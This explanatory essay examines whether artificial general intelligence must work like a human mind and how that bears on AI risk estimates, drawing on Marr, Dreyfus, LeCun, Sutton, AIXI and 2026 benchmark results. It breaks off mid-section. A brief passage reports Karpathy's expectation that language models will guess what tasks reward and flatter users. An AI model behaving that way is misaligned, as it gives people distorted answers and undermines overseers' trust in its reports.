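# Must artificial general intelligence be designed like a human mind, and what difference does that make to estimates of AI risk?

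## What does "human-like design" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think AGI would have to work like the human mind, or that engineers would have to copy it from a brain, while others think very different designs would work too. In this dispute, "human-like design" means that a system resembles humans in how it works, including its algorithms, structure, way of learning and motives, regardless of what it can do.

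People draw conclusions about AI risk from whether AGI must be designed like a human mind. These include conclusions about the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If neuroscientists must understand the brain before anyone can build AGI, it may be a long way off. People have some experience of what an AGI with human motives might do, but their intuitions about other people would be a poor guide to an AGI that shared none of those motives.

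### Performing like a person and working like one

AGI has no agreed definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, and many of the proposed definitions come from companies trying to build it. The paper mentions a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. She compares the coding ability of Claude, Anthropic's model, with that of the company's top engineers. Coding ability alone would not make a model AGI if the standard is most or all cognitive tasks.

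*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several of the competing standards for AGI. OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make up "most". Expert surveys often ask about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another approach starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from test results, and divides general intelligence into ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) likewise measures AGI against the cognitive abilities of well-educated individuals, and leaves out economic output and physical skills such as motor control.

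These standards differ, but they all concern performance. Google DeepMind researchers made this explicit in a 2023 analysis of nine definitions and case studies of AGI. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), what a system can do matters most, and how it does it is secondary. The analysis does require some abilities that concern the system's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask a human for clarification, but an observer can test those from outside too.

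Researchers have judged machine intelligence by comparison with humans since the field began. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes two of the field's founders: John McCarthy wanted machines to behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human, and Marvin Minsky wanted them to do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Both describe what a machine should do, without requiring its design to resemble the human mind.

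Measuring machines against human abilities can still introduce hidden assumptions about design. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of digit span, the length of a string of digits that someone can repeat back. In children it correlates well with other intellectual abilities, but even a very limited computer can do the task trivially. A psychologist can infer a lot from a child's score because children's minds work in roughly the same way, but the inference fails for a machine that works differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which bases its list of abilities on human cognitive science, similarly acknowledges that parts of human cognition may not matter for artificial systems, and that those systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

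Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, raised the possibility in 1950 that a machine could think in a very different way from a person. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing then raised an objection. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but fail the game because what it does is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it would not matter for a machine that did play the game well. McCarthy later described the test as one-sided, because a machine that passes should count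 as intelligent, but an intelligent machine might know too little about people to imitate one.

### Simulating thought or engineering intelligence

Two research programmes developed on either side of this gap. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set out to reproduce human thinking itself. The title of Newell and Simon (1961) describes the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early reasoning program, as "A Program that Simulates Human Thought". By that standard, a program should reach the right answer in the way a person would. Newell and Simon later proposed that manipulating symbols, which they believed human minds and computers both do, is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. On that view, any general intelligence must resemble the human mind in this respect.

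McCarthy took the engineering side, writing that AI "does not have to confine itself to methods that are biologically observable" and that researchers may use far more computation than any person could perform. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level with only a few of the intellectual mechanisms a human player uses and made up the difference with enormous amounts of calculation. He regarded this as a sign that their designers had not understood the missing mechanisms, but not as a reason to deny that the programs could play.

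He also thought it very likely that an AI's mechanisms could usefully be organised differently from a person's. He described one line of research that imitates human psychology or physiology and another that studies the problems that anything with goals faces in the world, and he expected both to succeed eventually. In 2007 he called the two a race in which "both racers seem to be walking".

### Marr's three levels

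The neuroscientist David Marr provided terms that distinguish more precisely between performing alike and working alike. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) argues that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. The computational theory covers what the device computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. Hardware implementation covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

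Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which adds prices instead of multiplying them because of what shoppers and shops expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles and paying for each should change the total. Anyone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should have spent nothing overall. Mathematically, these conditions define addition, whatever numerals or wiring the machine uses.

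Turing used the sum 34957 + 70764 as a specimen question. A child adds the decimal digits from right to left, carries where necessary, and gets 105721. Pocket calculators, according to Marr, mostly work in decimal too, so the child and the calculator may use the same algorithm on completely different hardware. A general-purpose computer usually converts the numbers to binary, adds them, and converts the result back. It has electronic circuits like the calculator's, but uses a different representation and different steps. All three compute the same function. Two systems can therefore produce the same results, or have similar hardware, and still use different algorithms.

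Mistakes are more revealing than correct answers. In Turing's specimen dialogue the player pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105621, which is 100 too low. That is exactly what comes out if someone adds in decimal and forgets to carry from the tens column to the hundreds. A binary adder that lost a single carry would miss by a power of two, such as 64 or 128. Marr makes the general point that different algorithms fail in very different ways under pressure, and he relied on it in his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio designed two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both served the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first and does use something roughly like the second. (The method has limits where a machine has reason to imitate people. A good player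 of Turing's game could forget to carry on purpose.)

This shows less about general intelligence than it may seem to. Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely", and the coupling matters because an algorithm that suits one kind of hardware may run badly on another. Connections in a brain outnumber nerve cells by about ten thousand to one, while the conventional computers of his day had roughly as many connections as logic gates. Someone who thinks AGI must be human-like could accept all three levels and still argue that very few algorithms could work for a task as demanding as general intelligence.

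Addition is also an unusually simple example, because a few conditions fully define the task. Nobody has such conditions for intelligence. McCarthy conceded that researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. Marr's levels therefore establish only that the same performance does not logically require the same mechanism. Whether other mechanisms could in fact produce general intelligence is an empirical question.

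### Five respects of likeness, and five routes to AGI

A machine can resemble a person in at least five ways. It can use similar algorithms, which is similarity at the middle of Marr's three levels of analysis. It can have a similar large-scale structure, with parts that correspond to human memory, perception or the evaluation of outcomes, and similar connections between them. It can have a similar learning history, having learned from similar sources in a similar order. It can have similar motives, meaning that it tends to pursue similar things. And it can be made of the same physical material.

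A machine can be like a human in one of these ways but not in another. Two people with much the same learning mechanisms grow up with different beliefs because they had different childhoods, and a machine with those mechanisms might acquire quite different motives if its designers rewarded it for different things. Turing gave a reason to discount likeness of material. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical but in a sense equivalent to the electronic kind, so Turing discounted the importance people attach to nervous systems and modern computers both running on electricity. He advised looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

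Five routes to AGI recur in the debate. Whole brain emulation is software that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, which Anna Salamon wrote with a co-author around 2011, stresses that engineers could in principle make such a copy without understanding how the brain works in detail. Brain-like AGI would use the brain's main principles of learning and motivation without copying any individual brain.

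A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training through feedback and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards for outcomes and learns to act in ways that get more of them. An agent built on a world model uses an internal model to predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions, and chooses what to do based on those predictions. In reinforcement learning from scratch, the system learns from trial and reward alone, without human examples.

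Those last three routes are forms of de novo AI, which means AI that engineers create without copying a brain. Brain-like AGI sits near the border, since its designers would borrow principles from the brain but copy nobody. In rough terms, the likeness to a person on each route looks like this:

| Route | Algorithms | Large-scale structure | Learning history | Motives | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
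| Whole brain emulation | Same, as far down as the copy goes | Same | Inherited from the person | Same at the start | Different |
| Brain-like AGI | Similar in main principles | Similar | Its own, perhaps like a childhood | Depends on the drives designers build in | Different |
| LLM | Disputed | Mostly different | Human writing, then feedback | Disputed; human text and training both shape them | Different |
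| World-model agent | Similar in planning by prediction | Some matching parts | Varies | Depends on the objective designers set | Different |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | Whatever training finds | Usually different | Trial and reward, no human examples | Depends on the reward | Different |

These categories can overlap. An LLM can be part of an agent with a world model, and a brain-like system might learn mostly by reinforcement. The 2011 draft had a related problem when it divided digital intelligence into "transparent" AI (which its programmers largely understand), "opaque" AI (which its creators do not), whole brain emulation, and hybrids. One reader objected that transparency is an attribute of a system, whereas emulation is a way to make one. The objection seems right, and it also applies to human likeness. A brain emulation and a machine with nothing human about it could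 both be completely opaque to the engineers who ran them.

### Necessary, likeliest or safest

People who favour human-like design may be making any of three claims. The necessity claim is that AGI is impossible without it. The likelihood claim is that the first AGI will probably have a human-like design. The safety claim is that a human-like AGI would be less dangerous than the alternatives, perhaps because alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, would be easier.

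The necessity claim implies that any AGI that arrives will be human-like, but the reverse does not follow. A researcher might expect the brain to provide the first successful design because it is the only working example, and still think that other designs are possible. The safety claim is independent of both. Someone could believe that brain emulations would be the safest form of AGI and also that another design will almost certainly arrive first, which would be a reason to change course rather than to feel reassured. Different evidence also bears on each claim. A single AGI with an alien design would refute the necessity claim but leave open whether a human-like one would have been safer.

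Anyone making one of these claims also needs to specify in what respect AGI would be human-like. "AGI must be human-like" might mean that it must learn by something like the brain's algorithms, which is at least arguable, or that it must want what people want, which is a much stronger claim. Much confusion comes from defending the first claim and then drawing conclusions about risk from the second.

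Those conclusions affect a risk estimate in two places. The estimate multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by some date, which comes from a timeline (a forecast of when AGI will arrive), by the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of AGI by a certain year at 60% and the conditional risk at 10%. The risk from AGI that arrives by that year is then 6%. If they become convinced that AGI must wait for a theory of the brain and halve the first number, the risk falls to 3%. Halving it again because such an AGI would have human motives would also require the safety claim, which cannot be established just by arguing about what intelligence requires.

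## Must general intelligence work the way ours does?

The argument that AGI must be human-like usually starts from the fact that humans are the only known example of general intelligence. Chimpanzees and chess programs both fall short of it in some way. If only one design has ever worked, perhaps engineers should expect to need that one.

But one success shows that a design works without showing how many others would. Evolution also faced constraints that engineers don't. It had to make every brain by modifying an earlier one, using slow cells and about 20 watts of power. And the first species on a planet to take up science will probably find no rivals, however many designs are possible, because it starts looking before any have had time to appear.

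The argument was stronger while every alternative kept failing, but those failures support it only as long as they continue. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) conceded that every path to AI had "proved surprisingly difficult to date", and thought the failures should lower people's confidence.

Other animals offer a little independent evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago, and more than half of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, yet octopuses solve puzzles. New Caledonian crows make tools without the layered cortex that mammals have. Chalmers accepts in *The Singularity: A Reply* that parallel evolution, as in octopuses, is evidence that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. None of these animals has general intelligence in the sense that matters here, and they all think with neurons. They suggest that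 the large-scale structure of an intelligent brain can vary, but they are much weaker evidence about whether its algorithms can.

### Bodies and world models

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, made the classic argument from the body in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He was criticising the programme of Newell and Simon, who thought intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols by rules. Dreyfus replied that a rule needs a further rule for when to apply it, which needs another, and that people escape the regress through skill. Someone who walks into a kitchen sees at once what matters there, because they have hands, get hungry and grew up around kitchens. A program with a large store of facts has to work out which ones are relevant, and has no good way to start. In a 2007 paper he went further and argued that a generally intelligent machine would have to be like us in almost every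 respect, with a model of a body very like ours and with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he attacked, since hand-written rules never produced common sense. But as Chalmers notes, Dreyfus's argument doesn't rule out a machine that works by "subsymbolic" processes, such as a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. An LLM is such a network, and it picks out the relevant words in a passage without anyone having written rules for relevance. The regress shows that competence can't consist entirely of rules, but not that the rest has to come from a human body.

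If a body does turn out to be necessary, engineers can supply one. Chalmers replies to critics who stressed embodiment and culture that the AI could be put in a robot among other intelligent systems, or its surroundings could be simulated too. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, similarly suggests giving the system a virtual body, or virtual hormones if those matter. He also mentions Christopher Nolan, who became an acclaimed author and poet despite lifelong quadriplegia. The example counts against any need for motor control, but less against a need for senses, since Nolan could see and hear.

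More recent versions of the argument focus on what a system learns from. In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI "must arise through integrated perception, embodiment, and grounded reasoning, not scale alone". They think a network that predicts the next word learns patterns in language but not the causal understanding people get from acting in the world, and that more training or a larger network won't fix this. They were writing about models such as GPT-4 and Grok 3.

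The best-known advocate of this position is Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until late 2025 and then founded AMI Labs to build world models. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a Chinese-language account of a 2026 interview with him, describes two defects in LLMs that he thinks can't be patched. In his view, LLMs have no internal simulator to predict the effects of an action. They also can't plan by searching through possible actions, and instead compare which piece of text sounds more like a good plan. For example, when asked whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many LLMs said yes because it was close, and overlooked the need to bring the car.

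LeCun supports this with a calculation. Public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes (a hundred trillion). He told a summit in Delhi in February that a child takes in roughly as much through its eyes in four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. A Chinese-language report, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives the arithmetic. LLM developers train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a word) at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which makes 115 trillion bytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 trillion bytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

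The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also requires that visual data contain something essential that text leaves out. The number of bytes is a poor guide to that, because one second of vision looks much like the next, while text is already a compressed record of what people think worth recording. Children born blind develop general intelligence without any visual data, although they have touch, hearing and movement, which a text-only model lacks. Even if LeCun is right about text, most leading models now train on images as well.

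LeCun's alternative is an architecture called JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignores details that nobody could predict. For example, someone who pushes an open bottle full of water knows that it may fall, but not which way it will fall or how it will reflect the light. JEPA isn't a copy of the brain either. The same 鉅亨網 account describes LeWorldModel, a JEPA system from March 2026 with only 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which succeeded 96% of the time on a control task called Push-T. This is an encouraging result on a small problem. LeCun would also keep LLMs as the language layer of a larger system.

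LeCun's argument, if it succeeds, rules out the pure LLM and requires a system that can predict and plan, but several kinds of machinery might do that. He doesn't even regard human intelligence as general. He told the Delhi audience that humans are "extremely specialised" and seem general to themselves because they can only imagine problems they understand.

### Learning from less data

People learn many things from far less experience than machines do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. Waymo's road total is about 130,000 times larger, a gap too big for any plausible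 change in the assumed speed to close.

The comparison overstates the teenager's advantage in two ways. A teenager arrives at the first lesson with about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and with whatever evolution built into the brain before that. Waymo's total also includes ordinary service driving, so it doesn't measure the minimum distance the system needed to learn. The gap would shrink if someone could correct for both, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

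Language gives a similar ratio. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on as much language as a child encounters. Twenty trillion tokens is about 200,000 times that.

This argument is in tension with LeCun's calculation. If a four-year-old has already taken in as many bytes as the largest LLM, the child isn't learning from little data. An advocate of human-like design could reconcile the two by saying that children need few words because they have already learned through sight and touch what the words are about. That is plausible, but the child's advantage may then come partly from the kind of data rather than from a better algorithm.

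Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued for a better algorithm in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's game-playing network practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional player managed after two. Improved versions came close to the human score, but only after the same amount of practice. People could also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining. Lake and his colleagues proposed that machines should build causal models, start with an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and make new concepts by recombining old ones.

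Four years later, a system called EfficientZero reached 109% of human performance on the median game in a set of 26 Atari games, after two hours of play on each. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which supports Lake and his colleagues' view that models are valuable. But it started with no intuitive physics or psychology, and it lagged well behind people on some games.

The BabyLM results support the same conclusion. In the 2023 round, entrants trained models on either 10 million or 100 million words. On the competition's tests, the winners, which used a modified version of a standard architecture, beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving the model simple material before difficult material, roughly as children are taught, but this mostly failed. In 2024 the winner combined two common training objectives, scores rose strongly with the amount of computation,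 and no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. That last result is some evidence against the idea that sight makes words easier to learn, though captioned pictures provide much less than a child's experience does. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, so they don't show how little data general intelligence needs.

A system with poor data efficiency can compensate by using more data when data are plentiful. Its inefficiency becomes a barrier when data are scarce, as in a new job with no written record or a robot's first week in an unfamiliar house.

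### An algorithm already known to work

Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that brain-like algorithms "can definitely reach AGI", because by definition they can do everything intelligent that people and human societies do. LLMs have no such guarantee, and he doubts that they can work things out far beyond what humans have already written. He thinks billions of today's LLMs couldn't develop language, science and a world economy from nothing, as billions of humans did, even in thousands of years, because they can't invent language without having it in their training data. He also points out that no current LLM could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of annual revenue over several years without human help.

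The human brain proves that an algorithm for general intelligence exists, but nobody can be certain of finding it soon. Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on a known type of reinforcement learning. Developers of LLMs already have working systems, but no proof that their approach will lead to general intelligence.

His test about inventing language is also harder than a test for AGI needs to be. Humans can pass it, as deaf children in Nicaragua showed by creating a sign language in the 1970s and 1980s, but a machine that failed it could still match people at most cognitive tasks in a world that already has language. The company test is better, because long projects without supervision are a large part of human work. Failing it today is good evidence that today's LLMs aren't AGI, but weaker evidence about their successors. Byrnes attributes LLMs' abilities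 overwhelmingly to imitation, and his prediction will become less secure if developers get more of those abilities from reinforcement learning.

None of this commits him to the view that general intelligence must work the way ours does. Someone can accept that the brain's algorithm would produce general intelligence, doubt that LLMs will, and still expect a third design to succeed.

### What the brain proves

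Chalmers set out the reasoning from the brain more formally, in two arguments that AGI will arrive within centuries unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI of human level.

According to the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

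Critics can attack either argument. They might deny that the brain is purely mechanical, or that anyone could copy it in enough detail. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the evolutionary argument. Intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck, and observers would still find themselves on a planet where it evolved, however rare such planets are. Because of this objection, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The objection also slightly supports the view that general intelligence must work like ours, because if evolution needed so much luck, workable designs may be rare.

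However, neither argument by itself supports the claim that general intelligence must work the way ours does. Emulation shows that a human-like design would be sufficient, but this doesn't imply that anything intelligent must be a copy of the brain. Chalmers acknowledged that the arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He listed artificial evolution and machine learning as other possible routes, and later added that these could take a path "quite different from that of human intelligence".

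People who think general intelligence needn't work the way ours does often compare AI with flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their standard AI textbook that artificial flight succeeded when engineers stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. Aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap their wings. They carry more and fly faster than any bird, but they can't land on a twig or find their own food.

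The comparison with flight proves only that a machine can sometimes match an animal's ability by other means. People still disagree about whether intelligence is like flight in this respect. Aircraft engineers also had a measurable goal and a theory of lift, and nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence. Birds and aeroplanes also have something in common, since both stay up by moving a wing through air, and the Wright brothers got an idea for controlling their aircraft from the way birds twist their wings. A supporter of LeCun could say that intelligence needs world models just as birds and aeroplanes need wings. Most people on the other side could accept that, because a machine with world models could still differ from a human mind in other ways.

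### An ideal agent with nothing human in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Their measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

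Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. So an agent's intelligence is its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity.

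An environment's weight falls steeply as the program it needs gets longer. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Human social life would need an enormously long program, so it would hardly count.

Hutter had already described the agent that does best on this measure, which he named AIXI. At each step it considers every program q that would have produced everything it has observed so far, and chooses the plan π with the largest value of:

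Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits and R(q, π) is the future reward the plan would earn if that program were the true environment. AIXI then takes the first action in the plan, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the process. It has no body, emotions, childhood or limits on its memory. If this counts as general intelligence, then human-like design isn't part of the concept.

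But nobody can build AIXI. To find the programs that fit its observations, AIXI would have to determine whether each possible program ever produces its next output, and Turing proved that no general method can do that. Hutter proposed a version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but even a limit of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, leaves about 10^30 candidates. Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation, which learned to play simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man. Jan Leike and Hutter later found that even the ideal AIXI depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and that an unlucky choice of language can leave it stuck in a bad policy because it never tries anything else.

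AIXI is therefore a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence must, by definition, work like ours, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine we could build must work that way. AIXI needs no shortcuts because it has unlimited computation. Real machines have limited time, memory and data, and the brain's shortcuts may be the only ones good enough for them.

### The Bitter Lesson

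Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human understanding. Chess programs won through massive search while many researchers were trying to encode how masters think, and the same thing happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced those that researchers had designed by hand. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover things as people do, rather than build in existing human discoveries.

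McCarthy regarded chess programs' reliance on calculation as a sign that their designers were missing some mechanism of thought. Sutton thinks the missing mechanism often wasn't needed. His evidence comes from fields where success is clearly measured and a program can easily search or practise, and much human work isn't like that. Still, researchers in each of these fields had wrongly expected human insight to be indispensable.

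Sutton doesn't see LLMs as another case of the lesson. They use huge amounts of computation, but they also rely heavily on human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called them a dead end. He said they learn to imitate what people write, and have no goal in the world and no way to learn from what happens after they act. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

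Sutton therefore rejects copying what humans know but recommends that machines learn as animals do. Some evidence supports the idea that evolution and engineering converge on the same learning methods. Transformer recounts that Sutton and Andrew Barto described an algorithm called temporal difference learning in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system appears to use it. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that there are few good learning algorithms. The discovery wasn't fully independent, though, because Sutton and Barto had drawn on psychologists' studies of animal conditioning. And if the convergence is real, it covers only one principle, which rats share with people, so using it wouldn't be enough to give a machine a human-like mind.

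### The benchmark record of 2025 and 2026

The ARC Prize foundation runs tests of abstract reasoning designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In one test, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. At least two members of the public solved each task without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). When the test came out in March 2025, ordinary LLMs scored 0% and models with extra reasoning training scored in single digits. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% and models from Google and Anthropic had scored above 93%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

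ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what LeCun and Sutton say LLMs can't do. It consists of small games without instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to act, see what happens and work out what counts as winning. When ARC Prize (2026) released it in March, humans scored 100% and the leading AI systems 0.26%. The early results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* were hardly better, but scores then rose quickly:

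| When in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best system at launch | 0.26% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2, harness unstated | 100% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The fair comparison between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is still a very large jump in two months.

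How Astra succeeded is as relevant as its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model turning unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", using its own shorthand to track objects and plan moves. With the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions, at least in simple worlds, or that they always need far more experience than a person to learn a new task. Someone who thinks LLMs learn less efficiently than people can reply that Astra had trained on trillions of tokens before its first move, though the human players also had a lifetime of experience.

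As far as outsiders know, the companies didn't model any of these systems on the brain. The systems descend from the transformer, a network architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text, and their artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones. If they became AGI, then AGI wouldn't need the brain's large-scale structure or material. It might not need human algorithms either, but that depends on how much training on human writing has made the systems work like people internally, and judging that requires evidence from inside the models.

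They haven't clearly become AGI, however. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Companies may also have practised on games in a similar style, which they could do even though the test games are private. So the benchmarks refute several confident predictions about what LLMs could never do, but some human-like ingredient may still be missing.

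### Robots and lasting memory

If an ingredient is missing, robotics is an obvious place to look for it. LeCun says no robot can yet do what a cat can do. Developers have tried extending LLMs to produce physical actions as well as words, but he considers that approach a failure. VLATest, a 2025 study cited by 鉅亨網, examined seven such models and found that a change in lighting or camera angle could sharply reduce their success. Developers also tend to need new demonstrations for each task, whereas what an LLM learns from text carries over to many uses.

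These failures could mean that robots need something like an animal's understanding of the physical world, or that they lack data, since nobody has an internet's worth of recorded movements to train them on. LeCun's world models test the first explanation. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a model he helped develop at Meta, moved objects it had never seen, but such systems still manage only short, specific tasks. Even a lasting failure in robotics might not prevent AGI, because several definitions, including the one in *A Definition of AGI*, leave out physical skill.

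Weakness in continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills during use, is harder to dismiss. A new employee improves over months, but developers normally fix an LLM's connection strengths when training ends, so it doesn't learn from a day's work the way a person does. LeCun makes the same complaint in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, which describes LLMs as confined to a limited window of text, with no long-term memory of past interactions.

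Developers mostly work around this by letting models keep notes, condense old conversations and look things up. Astra's two scores suggest that such methods can solve part of the problem. With the same underlying model, better handling of what it had already seen and thought raised the best result from 62.7% to 99.9%, without imitating how a brain stores memories. But a game lasts for a few hundred moves, while a job lasts for years, and much of what an experienced worker knows is skill that they couldn't write down. If models can't acquire that kind of skill without changing their connections as they go, developers will need a method closer to what brains do, though not necessarily the same one.

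## How human-like are today's AI systems?

Training on human writing could have made today's leading LLMs work like people, even if nobody modelled them on the brain. Whether it did so depends on what researchers measure.

### Animals and ghosts

In *The space of minds* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's AI team, compares the pressures that shaped animals and LLMs. In Karpathy's account, natural selection in a dangerous physical world gave animals drives for self-preservation, status and power, emotions such as fear and anger, and a lot of brain devoted to working out what others are doing. An LLM is under pressure mainly to predict human text, and after that to solve set problems and please users. Karpathy expects this to produce different habits, such as guessing what a task rewards and flattering the user.

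Andrej Karpathy has compared LLMs to ghosts, calling them "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents" in a passage quoted by lnebres in *speaking with ghosts*. He made the same point in an interview that Willison (2025) excerpts in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, saying that developers train LLMs by having them imitate people rather than by rerunning evolution. He added that developers could, and should, make LLMs somewhat more animal-like over time.

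The contrast between training and evolution is useful, but it doesn't settle how a system works. A system may predict what a frightened or ambitious person will write next more accurately if it has something that functions like fear or ambition. Training could therefore reproduce some of the mechanisms that evolution produced, or it could find a simpler method that gives the same words. Researchers have to examine the system's internal workings to find out which it did.

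### Predicting brain activity from an LLM

Some researchers compare an LLM's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it reads, with brain recordings from people reading or hearing the same text. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this in *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), using 43 language models and three sets of recordings. They used most of the material to fit a linear formula that predicted brain activity from a model's activations, then tested the formula on the rest. They scored each model by dividing the correlation between predicted and actual activity by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. If noise caps the correlation at 0.4 and a model reaches 0.3, it scores 75%. The best models scored close to 100% on some of the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain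 activity.

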